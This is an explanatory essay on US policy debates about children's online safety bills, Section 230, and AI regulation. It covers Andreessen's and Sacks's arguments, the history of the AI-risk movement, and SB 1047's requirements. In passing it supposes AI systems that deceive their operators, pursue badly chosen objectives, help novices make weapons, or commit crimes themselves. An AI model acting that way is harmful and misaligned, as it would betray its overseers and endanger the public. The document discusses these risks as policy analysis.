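The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would affect far more companies. The 2024 version would have placed a "duty of care" on platforms, requiring them to take reasonable care to prevent their design features from contributing to eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, substance abuse and similar harms among minors. Platforms would also have had to switch on the strongest safeguards by default for young users and undergo independent audits every year. The Senate voted 86–1 to end debate, with only Paul against (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2024). Wyden and Lee joined him in opposing the bill in the final vote five days later.

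Opponents and supporters disagree mainly about whether a law can regulate a platform's design without regulating what people say on it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who co-wrote KOSA, compared it to rules on seatbelts and on toys with small parts (Congressional Record, 2024). Paul's answer appears in the Congressional Record under *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), the title of an unrelated bill that the Senate used as a vehicle for KOSA. He said that if a website used endless scrolling to show children Shakespeare or algebra problems, nobody would call it harmful, so the harm must come from the content. He argued that a platform afraid of lawsuits over anxiety might therefore hide posts about climate change, guns or the war in Gaza.

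Paul's argument is strong for eating disorders, where the posts themselves are most of the problem, but weaker for features such as notifications at night, which can keep teenagers awake whatever posts they lead to. He also exaggerated the powers the bill would create. He called its Kids Online Safety Council a "censorship committee", but the council could only give advice. By then the sponsors had also left enforcement of the duty of care to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), so state attorneys general could sue only under other parts of the bill.

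The ACLU and EFF share Paul's worry about speech and also worry about privacy. The bill covered users whom a platform knew or should have known to be minors, which revived the old argument about age checks. Wyden was more concerned about encryption and anonymous accounts, which help young people communicate without being spied on. Communications Daily (2024) reported that he wanted the bill to say that such features were not harmful designs and that the FTC could not sue over "mere content recommendations". He obtained text stating that nothing in KOSA overrode Section 230, according to Techdirt's *KOSA Will Come To The Senate Floor On Tuesday* (2024), but still voted no.

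Wyden's other reason was political. He took seriously the fear that "a future MAGA administration" would press companies to remove information about gay and transgender people and about abortion (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Statement on the Kids Online Safety Act*, 2024). The digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2024) counted dozens of LGBTQ, civil-liberties and human-rights organisations against the bill. It also named Ocasio-Cortez and Maxwell Frost, a young progressive from Florida, as opponents in the House. Ocasio-Cortez's ally Bernie Sanders had voted for the bill in the Senate.

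The fear had some basis. In 2023 KOSA's Republican author, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, listed protecting children from transgender influence among conservatives' priorities shortly before she spoke about the bill, although her office denied any connection. The FTC would enforce the bill's duty of care. In July 2025, after Trump had dismissed its Democratic commissioners, the agency held a workshop on what it called the dangers of gender-affirming care for minors.

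But some on the left did not think the danger was reason enough to oppose the bill. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had worried about political censorship but became a co-sponsor once the bill focused on design. Several national LGBTQ organisations, including the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, dropped their opposition after changes to the bill in early 2024, while the ACLU and EFF kept theirs. The split largely follows Moy's distinction between civil-rights and civil-liberties groups.

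Conservatives had a similar fear about different officials. The Hill's *These 3 senators voted against children online safety bills* reported that Lee thought the FTC would censor political and religious views it disliked. The anti-abortion group Students for Life Action expected its own posts to be removed. Paul quoted that group and the ACLU in the same speech, and said that Democratic appointees would treat pro-gun speech as harmful while Republican appointees would treat anti-gun speech as harmful. This is probably the objection that appeals most across party lines, because legislators need only imagine the other side in office.

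Lee and Wyden don't agree about children's safety in general. Lee complained that KOSA ignored online pornography, and his own bill, the SCREEN Act, would make pornographic websites verify ages. Wyden objected to that bill on 10 July 2024, less than three weeks before they voted together. In the Congressional Record's *The Shielding Children's Retinas from Egregious Exposure on the Net Act* (2024), he said he wrote Section 230 so that companies could offer families tools to filter content for themselves.

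Free-market libertarians also prefer to leave decisions to families, but for broader reasons. Writers at Cato, R Street and *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argue that parents know their children better than regulators do and that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. *Reason*'s *KOSA Moves Forward in Congress, Threatening Free Speech and Encryption* called KOSA a "censorship bill disguised as a child protection measure". Supporters reply that parents cannot redesign an app, and that the law already stops children from buying alcohol and tobacco rather than leaving the decision to families. Blackburn also quoted a school principal as saying that children could once get away from a bully by going home.

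Technology companies have an obvious interest in the outcome, and they fund some of the opposition. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, opposes KOSA and has sued many states over their social-media laws. Its arguments about free enterprise and free expression appeal to conservatives. Chamber of Progress, also industry-funded, describes itself as centre-left and warns about the effects on abortion and LGBTQ content. Companies' interests differ, however, and Microsoft and Snap endorsed KOSA. The lobby's funding is a reason to check its arguments, but civil-liberties groups without that interest made many of the same ones.

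### Mixed support, and opposite hopes for Section 230

The supporters are as mixed as the opponents. By the day of the vote, 72 senators had co-sponsored the bill from Blumenthal and Blackburn, who disagree about most things. Sanders and Elizabeth Warren voted for it, as did the conservatives Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley. So did Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, who have worked together against Section 230.

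Public opinion makes such alliances easy. In *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) writes that overwhelming majorities of both parties' voters want stronger protections on social media. He also cites a poll by the progressive group Navigator Research in which 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of Big Tech, social media and AI. Winsor wants Democrats to campaign on the issue, so he has a reason to stress its popularity, but the margins in Congress also suggest broad support.

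The two parties mostly want platforms to do the same thing about child safety, but they often disagree about what changing Section 230 should achieve. Many Democrats hope that removing its legal protection would make platforms take down more posts, while many Republicans hope it would make them take down fewer. In January 2020 Joe Biden called for Section 230 to be revoked immediately because Facebook was spreading falsehoods. That December President Trump, angry that platforms had labelled and restricted conservatives' posts, vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode the veto.

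Both hopes have some basis in what happened before Congress passed Section 230. In 1991 a court found that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. In 1995 another court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company could therefore reduce its risk either by moderating very little or by trying to remove everything that might bring a lawsuit. If Congress repealed the law, companies might face that choice again, and they might not all choose the same approach.

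Repealing Section 230 would not give either party quite what it wants. People still could not sue a platform over hate speech or falsehoods that the First Amendment protects. Repeal would matter more for defamation, harassment and dangerous products, and a cautious company might first delete users' accusations against people rich enough to sue. Republicans face a different obstacle, because platforms have First Amendment rights of their own.

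### Moody and Murthy

Texas and Florida tested that obstacle in 2021, after the largest platforms suspended Trump over the attack on the Capitol. Florida barred large platforms from banning political candidates. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. NetChoice and another trade association sued, and the federal appeals courts disagreed. One blocked most of Florida's law, and the other upheld Texas's.

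In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeal rulings and sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, such as private messaging. It did not strike down either law. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform that selects and arranges posts for a feed such as Facebook's is engaged in expression, much as a newspaper editor is. A state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. The ruling makes it hard for Republicans to reduce moderation by statute, with or without Section 230.

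Some progressives had wanted the states to win. The law professors Lawrence Lessig, Tim Wu and Zephyr Teachout disliked the laws but filed a brief supporting the states because they feared a ruling that would make platforms almost impossible to regulate. EFF supported NetChoice, which again put it closer to the industry than to the left's critics of corporate power.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same summer, was about officials who wanted more moderation. Missouri, Louisiana and five social-media users argued that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to sue, because they had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them in future. It therefore did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms or only tried to persuade them.

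Republican state officials were thus asking courts to stop government influence on moderation in one case and to let government dictate it in the other. The Biden administration opposed the Texas and Florida laws while defending its own requests for removals. Republicans could argue that a statute is public and anyone it affects can challenge it, while a call from the White House is neither public nor easy to challenge. The administration could argue that a company can refuse a request but not a statute. Both arguments are reasonable, but each side used the one that suited its view of how much platforms should take down.

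*Moody* has also weakened the platforms' legal protection. In August 2024 a federal appeals court used it in the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". The court reasoned that if a recommendation is the platform's own expression, Section 230 does not protect it, because the law covers only other people's speech. Two years later the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued, which let thousands of lawsuits against social-media companies go ahead. Mike Masnick of Techdirt considers the ruling seriously damaging, because he thinks the statute was valuable mainly for letting companies get weak cases dismissed early and cheaply. Judges may end up narrowing Section 230 more than Congress has.

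### Where the bills and laws stand in late 2026

KOSA is still not law. The House never voted on the Senate's 2024 version, partly because House Republican leaders worried about censorship, and the bill died when that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a broader package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117. It would require "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, but it omits KOSA's duty of care.

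Those 117 votes are a poor measure of opposition to regulation. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), an official at the free-speech group FIRE warned that the bill would give the government unprecedented power over the internet. A law professor at a briefing by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation thought it would shield companies from families' lawsuits. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, responded that states could still pass stricter laws, including a duty of care.

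Blumenthal had already called the revised package "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). After the House passed it, he and Blackburn called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved the two senators' own bill on 5 August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The two chambers therefore support different children's safety bills, and unless they agree on one before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

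Section 230 also remains in force. In December 2025 Durbin and Graham introduced a bill to repeal it two years after the bill's enactment, and Blackburn, Blumenthal and Hawley joined them, but Congress has not passed the bill. A narrower proposal from Hawley and Durbin has come closer to passing. It would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill included the proposal. Durbin, who retires in January, was urging Congress to pass the defence bill before then.

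Age verification has advanced further, mostly in the states. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires a website to check its users' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so a state may require proof of age even though this burdens adults. The Court applied a more lenient test than it had in *Reno v. ACLU*. At least 21 other states already had similar laws.

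The *Paxton* ruling does not settle what states may do about social media, where most posts are lawful for children to read. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law that requires age checks and parental consent for minors' accounts while NetChoice's challenge continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That November, with a challenge still pending, an appeals court let Florida enforce a law that keeps children under 14 off some platforms. A few weeks later a federal judge struck down Louisiana's age-verification law.

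Federal law could lead to more age checks without openly requiring them. The KOSA portion of the KIDS Act states that it does not require age verification, but EFF's Joe Mullin, writing on Techdirt, expects companies to check everybody's age because they would be liable for mistakes about who is a teenager. Some companies already check ages for certain features. The gaming platform Roblox, which senators have criticised over child exploitation, now requires an age check before anyone can use its chat.

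## Free-market libertarians and technology investors against AI regulation

The free-market libertarians who oppose online-safety bills mostly oppose AI bills as well. On AI, their allies include wealthy technology investors such as Marc Andreessen, who use many of the same arguments as Cato and R Street. But these investors also have money at stake, and they want more from government than libertarians usually do.

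### The case against new rules

Their most serious argument is that delaying AI could lead to preventable deaths. If AI could bring a cancer drug to patients two years sooner, a law that held AI back by two years would mean that some people died waiting for the drug. Nobody can name those people, so legislators hear mainly from people whom a technology has already harmed. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen called deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". The argument is stronger against laws that cause longer delays. A ban on training larger models might delay new treatments by years. SB 53 lets a developer release a model as soon as it has published a report on it, so it would probably delay them very little.

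Free-market institutes defend "permissionless innovation", the general rule that people may launch a product without asking officials first and the law deals with harms when they appear. The opposite approach, the precautionary principle, requires developers to show that a product is safe before selling it. Libertarians cite the internet, which the Clinton administration largely left to private companies in the 1990s, and contrast that policy with Europe's. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* attributes Europe's weakness in digital technology to layers of restrictive policy. Europe also has less venture capital and a market divided by language and law, so regulation is probably only part of the explanation.

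On this view, existing law already covers most harms. A landlord who uses software to reject Black tenants breaks the same law as one who does it by hand, and fraud is illegal even if a chatbot writes the emails. Opponents of regulation also complain that new rules cost small companies more than large ones, and Europe's 2018 privacy law offers some evidence for this. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent for European users in the week after enforcement began. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors than those owned by Google or Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

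Open-source developers object specifically to laws that would hold them responsible for what other people do with their models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot do this, nor can it correct or recall the copies. Universities and start-ups rely on such free models. AI-risk advocates see the inability to recall a dangerous model as a good reason to check it before release.

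The last argument is about China. R Street called the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, a wake-up call, and warned that authoritarian governments would gain influence if regulation weakened Western companies. But China also regulates its companies, which must register public chatbots with the state and keep the answers politically acceptable. A heavy licensing system could still cause the United States to lose its lead, but a requirement to publish test results is unlikely to.

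### Andreessen's June 2023 essay

Andreessen combined these arguments in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful models.

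Andreessen begins the essay by arguing that human intelligence has improved nearly everything people care about and that AI will multiply it, so developing AI is a moral obligation. He regards the fear of AI as a moral panic like earlier ones over electric light and radio. He concedes that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but says panic makes serious problems harder to deal with.

He then uses an old idea from economics to explain who wants regulation. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society. Bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In AI, the "Baptists" sincerely fear catastrophe, while the "bootleggers" are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals. The bootleggers usually win, he says, because they are cynical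 and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The biggest banks have since grown much bigger. But American banking had been consolidating since the 1980s, so the law cannot explain all of that growth.

Andreessen adds that anyone paid a salary to warn about AI is probably a bootlegger too. The same standard counts against him, since his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures from The Information reported by TIME. He accepts that exposing people's motives doesn't refute their arguments, and then turns to the risks themselves.

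Andreessen argues that AI won't cause extinction because it is mathematics and code, which people own and control. He says evolution did not shape it to fight for survival, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also calls the fear of extinction unscientific, because the people who hold it do not say what evidence would prove them wrong, and compares them to an apocalyptic cult. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, doesn't think AI will kill everyone either, but complained that Andreessen had mostly called his opponents names. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen promises AI tutors with infinite patience and compassion in the same essay that compares AI to a toaster.

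Andreessen's toaster comparison doesn't address the main worry. A chess program isn't alive and has no desires, yet it reliably beats its opponents. People who warn about AI risk fear that a far more capable system will pursue a badly chosen objective in the same way, and companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks toward a goal. Andreessen's demand for a test is fairer. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but researchers can test narrower claims, such as whether a model will deceive its operators or help a novice make a weapon.

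On jobs, Andreessen argues that it is a fallacy to think the economy contains a fixed amount of work. Machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and the new demand creates new jobs. That has generally been true of past technologies. His firm repeated the argument in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) contrasted it with the economist Anton Korinek's view that AGI would be different because labour would become "optional for the economy". If machines could do the new jobs as well as the old ones, the extra spending would go to machines rather than workers. Andreessen replies that prices would then fall almost to zero, which would help people who still have an income. He also expects that the owners of AI will not keep the gains, because they will make more money by selling AI to everybody.

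Andreessen accepts one of the standard fears, that AI will help bad people do bad things. His remedy is to enforce existing criminal law and use AI for defence. He says he knows of no proposed misuse that isn't already a crime. That is probably close to true for people who misuse AI, but the law has dealt much less with developers who release a model without checking whether it could help somebody make a pathogen. Defence is also easier in some fields than in others. A company can use AI to find and fix its own software flaws before a criminal finds them, but a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture.

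He concludes that the greatest danger is China achieving global dominance in AI. He wants large companies and start-ups to build as fast as they can, with no protection for the large companies, no subsidies for the start-ups and no regulatory barriers to open-source models.

### From content moderation to AI alignment

The essay's discussion of "harmful" output has had the most political influence. Andreessen, who has been on the board of Facebook's parent company since 2008, draws on what he calls the social-media "trust and safety" wars. He accepts that no platform can allow everything, since almost every society bans child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a system exists for removing even the worst material, officials and pressure groups demand that it remove more. "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability," he writes. He thinks the same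 people are now making the same demands of AI under the name of alignment, and that the stakes are higher because AI will probably become the "control layer" for everything else. In a later interview reported by UnHerd, he called political control of AI "a thousand times more dangerous" than political control of social media.

Researchers worried about losing control of AI were using the word "alignment" years before ChatGPT, so Andreessen is wrong to say that people who fear extinction speak of "AI safety" and people who fear social harms speak of "alignment". The mistake matters because it lets him treat two groups as one. The confusion does have a technical reason, because companies use similar training methods to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb and to stop it from telling an offensive joke, and employees who can do the first can also do the second. In February 2024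 Google had to suspend its chatbot's pictures of people after it drew German soldiers of the Nazi era as Black and Asian. No law had required the chatbot to draw them that way, so the episode is better evidence of what a company may do with its own model than of what a regulator would do.

The slippery slope has not proved inevitable on social media either. Elon Musk cut Twitter's moderation staff heavily after buying the company in 2022, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025. Political pressure on platforms can evidently reduce moderation as well as increase it.

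Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 went further in grouping his opponents together. It describes a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that has gone by twelve names, among them "existential risk", "trust and safety", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he would have had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing innovation if he had left out the list. The list is also poor political analysis, because it groups Timnit Gebru's field with the existential-risk movement she criticises.

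### Vance in Paris and Sacks in the White House

Vice President JD Vance raised both complaints, about incumbents and about censorship, at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In a recording on Dailymotion, he said that the people most eager for regulation very often have "an incumbent advantage in the market". When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Just before that, he had warned against letting "massive players" dominate AI and use it to censor users or control their thoughts.

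Vance connected safety to censorship mainly because he feared that the firms asking for safety rules would also decide what AI told people. He also complained about European governments, and CBS News reported that he criticized the EU's Digital Services Act for "policing so-called misinformation". That law mostly covers online platforms and was not written to prevent AI catastrophes. Vance didn't dismiss safety altogether. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him as saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window". R Street welcomed the speech and likewise described European regulation as both precautionary and "speech-limiting".

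David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom President Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, came to AI regulation from the argument over Twitter. In an interview with Torenberg, *David Sacks' Intellectual Journey*, he called the company's trust-and-safety team a "euphemistically named censorship department" and complained about its regular meetings with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. He is similarly suspicious of people who shape AI models. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* reported that he feared "Orwellian AI", which would lie to people and rewrite history for political ends. He was speaking on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In its summary of the episode, *David Sacks* (2025), the firm promised to expose the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies.

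Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI in an essay as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in it.

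Sacks also blames philanthropists. In his theory of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", effective-altruist billionaires spent about $1 billion turning the public against AI (Roytburg, 2025). Such donors did fund much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risk, but that doesn't make the research wrong. Their funding is also unlikely to explain most of the public's distrust, since people have their own reasons to worry about jobs and privacy. The tech right also spends heavily to influence opinion, through groups such as Leading the Future.

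### Do incumbents want AI regulation?

The people who accuse large AI companies of wanting regulation have often worked with those companies to prevent it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though large AI companies should support safety laws if those laws protect them. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, and in November 2024 it issued a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed the statement in *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, alongside the needs of start-ups, which they call "Little Tech".

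Supporters of the capture theory can answer that companies want some kinds of regulation and not others. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could have kept newcomers out, while SB 1047 would mainly have exposed his own company to lawsuits and penalties. A company may therefore oppose one bill and still hope for a friendlier federal regulator. They can also point to Anthropic, which gave SB 1047 qualified support after amendments and later endorsed SB 53. And a rule can protect incumbents that never asked for it, because they can afford to comply.

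The first answer is convincing about licensing. The other two are harder to apply to SB 53, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI, Google and Meta, must follow the same rules, while a start-up below the threshold escapes most of them. The present law therefore burdens Anthropic more than the small companies Anthropic is accused of trying to suppress, although a growing company might cross the threshold or face a different law in each of the fifty states.

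### Opinions and weapons tests

The censorship argument has a similar weakness. A rule against "misinformation" requires somebody to decide which statements are false, and that person may favour one party. But a test of whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent measures the model's capability, regardless of its politics. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 was about opinions. AI-risk advocates disagree among themselves about censorship, and Horowitz and Andreessen's summary of their own discussion mentions "growing internal conflicts" over it in the AI-safety community.

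The camp has two replies. The first is that instructions are information, so a law that stops a model from giving them restricts what people may read. Few libertarians would use this argument to defend a recipe for nerve gas, but the problem is real for ordinary chemistry or computer security, where the same answer may help a student and a criminal. The second reply is that institutions expand beyond their original purposes. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2018 to protect infrastructure such as power grids and voting systems from attack. During the 2020 election, its staff also sent social-media companies posts that state officials considered false. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI similarly combined reporting on dangerous capabilities with measures against algorithmic discrimination.

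These examples are a better argument for writing a law carefully than for having no law. Legislators can list the dangers that officials may test for and explicitly exclude viewpoints. EFF had objected that SB 1047's list was open-ended. The Trump administration also treats testing for dangers as separable from judging viewpoints. In 2025 it renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it testing models for cyber and biological risks, but ordered the removal of references to misinformation from federal guidance on AI.

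### Where libertarians and the tech right part

In his manifesto, Andreessen cites the economist Friedrich Hayek on why central planning fails. But to defeat China, he wants companies, scientists and governments to work "in concert" until American and Western AI dominates the world. Jacobs suspected that Andreessen minded government only when it regulated him, and not when it paid him, whereas a consistent libertarian would worry about both.

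Most free-market institutes, like the tech right, favour federal preemption of state AI laws, although a libertarian might want states to compete with different laws. The institutes reason that a developer cannot easily build a separate model for each state, so California's rules would in effect govern everyone. The moratorium had support from both groups.

Libertarians and technology investors divide more clearly over political conditions on AI models. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Sacks championed the order, while Matthew Mittelsteadt of Cato criticised using government purchasing power to shape models' output. The order's defenders can reply that any customer may choose what it buys and that companies remain free to sell other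 models to the public. But developers may not want to maintain two versions, and some want to please the government anyway. 404 Media reported that when Sacks attacked Anthropic that October, the company assured the administration that its AI was not "woke". Andreessen and Sacks had warned about officials influencing the answers people get from AI, and officials on their own side were now doing so.

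The two groups also disagreed about government contracts in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz, argued that elected leaders rather than corporate executives should set the terms on which the military uses technology. Cato joined EFF and FIRE in a court brief supporting Anthropic, even though Anthropic favours frontier-model laws.

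## The politics of people who warn of AI catastrophe

Some of the first people to warn of catastrophic AI risk shared Andreessen's faith in technology and his dislike of government. The movement they started is now mostly left of centre. Since its first big legislative battle, in 2024, its members have argued about whether their best allies are on the left, on the right or in the technology industry.

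### From the extropians to effective altruism

The extropians were technology enthusiasts, many of them in California, who gathered around a magazine that Max More and Tom Bell founded in 1988 and a mailing list that began a few years later. They were transhumanists, meaning that they wanted to use technology to lengthen life, raise intelligence and escape the limits of the human body. Most of them also wanted as little government as possible. An early list of their principles included "spontaneous order", a phrase associated with Hayek that describes the order people create by trading and cooperating without a central plan.

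Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the mailing list as a teenager. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build superintelligence, an AI better than people at nearly every mental task, as soon as possible. He soon decided that such a machine would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to instill them, and his institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) turned to that problem instead. Thiel became an important early donor. He now thinks the most drastic proposals from the movement he helped fund, such as global control of computing power, are worse than the danger they are meant to prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also wrote on the list, founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005.

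In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website for people who wanted to reason better. Its regulars, who often call themselves rationalists, discouraged arguments about party politics because they thought these made people reason worse. Effective altruism began separately around the same time, partly among moral philosophers at Oxford who wanted people to give more to the world's poor. It recruited mainly at universities, where most students and staff lean left. The two communities came together over the idea that preventing human extinction would also protect everybody who might live in the future.

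Libertarians have since become a minority both in effective altruism and on LessWrong. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, surveyed about 3,500 members of the movement in 2022. Roughly three-quarters placed themselves on the left or centre-left and only about 3 percent on the right or centre-right. LessWrong has had more libertarians. In its 2014 survey of about 1,500 people, 39 percent chose "social democratic" as the closest label, 28 percent "liberal", 25 percent "libertarian" and fewer than 5 percent "conservative". Later LessWrong surveys have drawn far fewer people, including 558 in 2023.

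Neither community has a membership list to sample from, so both surveys rely on volunteers, and committed members are probably more likely to respond than occasional readers. Both surveys found so few conservatives that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the share of libertarians is much less certain, and the LessWrong figure is old. Neither survey specifically samples AI-risk advocates. They may include effective altruists who care only about malaria and miss Catholic conservatives who fear superintelligence but have never heard of LessWrong.

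The movement's money has also leaned left. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Moskovitz has also donated tens of millions of dollars to help Democrats win elections. These donations gave Republicans a reason to distrust AI-risk advocates before hearing their arguments.

### The free-market exception

Many people who warn of AI catastrophe still favour free markets. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, described AI-risk advocates as generally pro-science, "techno-optimist" and sceptical of massive state intervention in the economy. They may want fewer rules on housing, medicines and nuclear power but still want the government to restrain AI companies. These positions can be consistent, because the usual case for free markets rests on conditions that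 an AI catastrophe would not meet, though opponents see a contradiction.

Someone who buys a cheap ladder accepts some of the risk. If the ladder is defective and breaks, the injured buyer can sue, which gives the manufacturer a reason to make better ones. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything or agreed to any risk. Libertarians already accept that a factory may not poison a river that other people drink from, and the same principle applies to the larger harm of an AI catastrophe.

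The second condition for permissionless innovation is that people have time to learn from mistakes and correct harms after they appear. Nobody can reverse human extinction or recall an engineered pathogen or a published set of model weights. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, made this point about weights during the debate over SB 1047. He said that a developer cannot deal with irreversible harm by "putting 'illegal activity' outside the terms of service" (quoted in Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*).

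Compensation also fails, even for disasters that most people survive. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a release that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people. If the law values each life at $10 million, the damage would be $10 trillion and the expected cost to society $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If it expected to earn $1 billion from the release, it would go ahead, even though the expected cost to society is ten times that. No insurer could cover the difference. Lawsuits after a disaster therefore give the company too little reason to be careful, and a rule that applies before the release can correct this.

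Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that spends months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic, which sells frontier models, told Newsom that it doubted the free market or Congress would deal adequately with catastrophic risks. It thought serious misuse might be one to three years away.

The argument depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is negligible, the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any new technology, since somebody can always imagine a disaster. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds, calling the risks it addressed hypothetical and the science of AI safety underdeveloped. Officials also don't suffer the full consequences of their mistakes. A regulator who delays a cure doesn't have to compensate the patients who die waiting, and a government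 that gains control of the most powerful AI may be very hard to remove. These objections are good reasons to keep the exception narrow, but not to reject it.

The reasons for the exception also explain why a free-market supporter of SB 1047 might oppose a law on biased hiring software. They mostly do not apply there, because a rejected applicant can sue and recover lost wages. Progressives would want both laws, and that difference mattered once the two groups were working on the same bill.

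### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Wiener developed his interest in AI partly at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and amateur philosophers discussed the future. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist and prominent rationalist Scott Alexander, recounts the campaign for the resulting bill, relying mostly on anonymous sources on Wiener's side.

SB 1047 would have covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations, as well as versions of those models that another developer had spent more than $10 million modifying. Developers would have had to guard against "critical harms". Communications of the ACM's *California’s AI Act Vetoed* lists these as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical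 infrastructure; similar damage from crimes that an AI commits itself; and other comparably serious harms.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm. The bill would have prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" remained, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers to the state.

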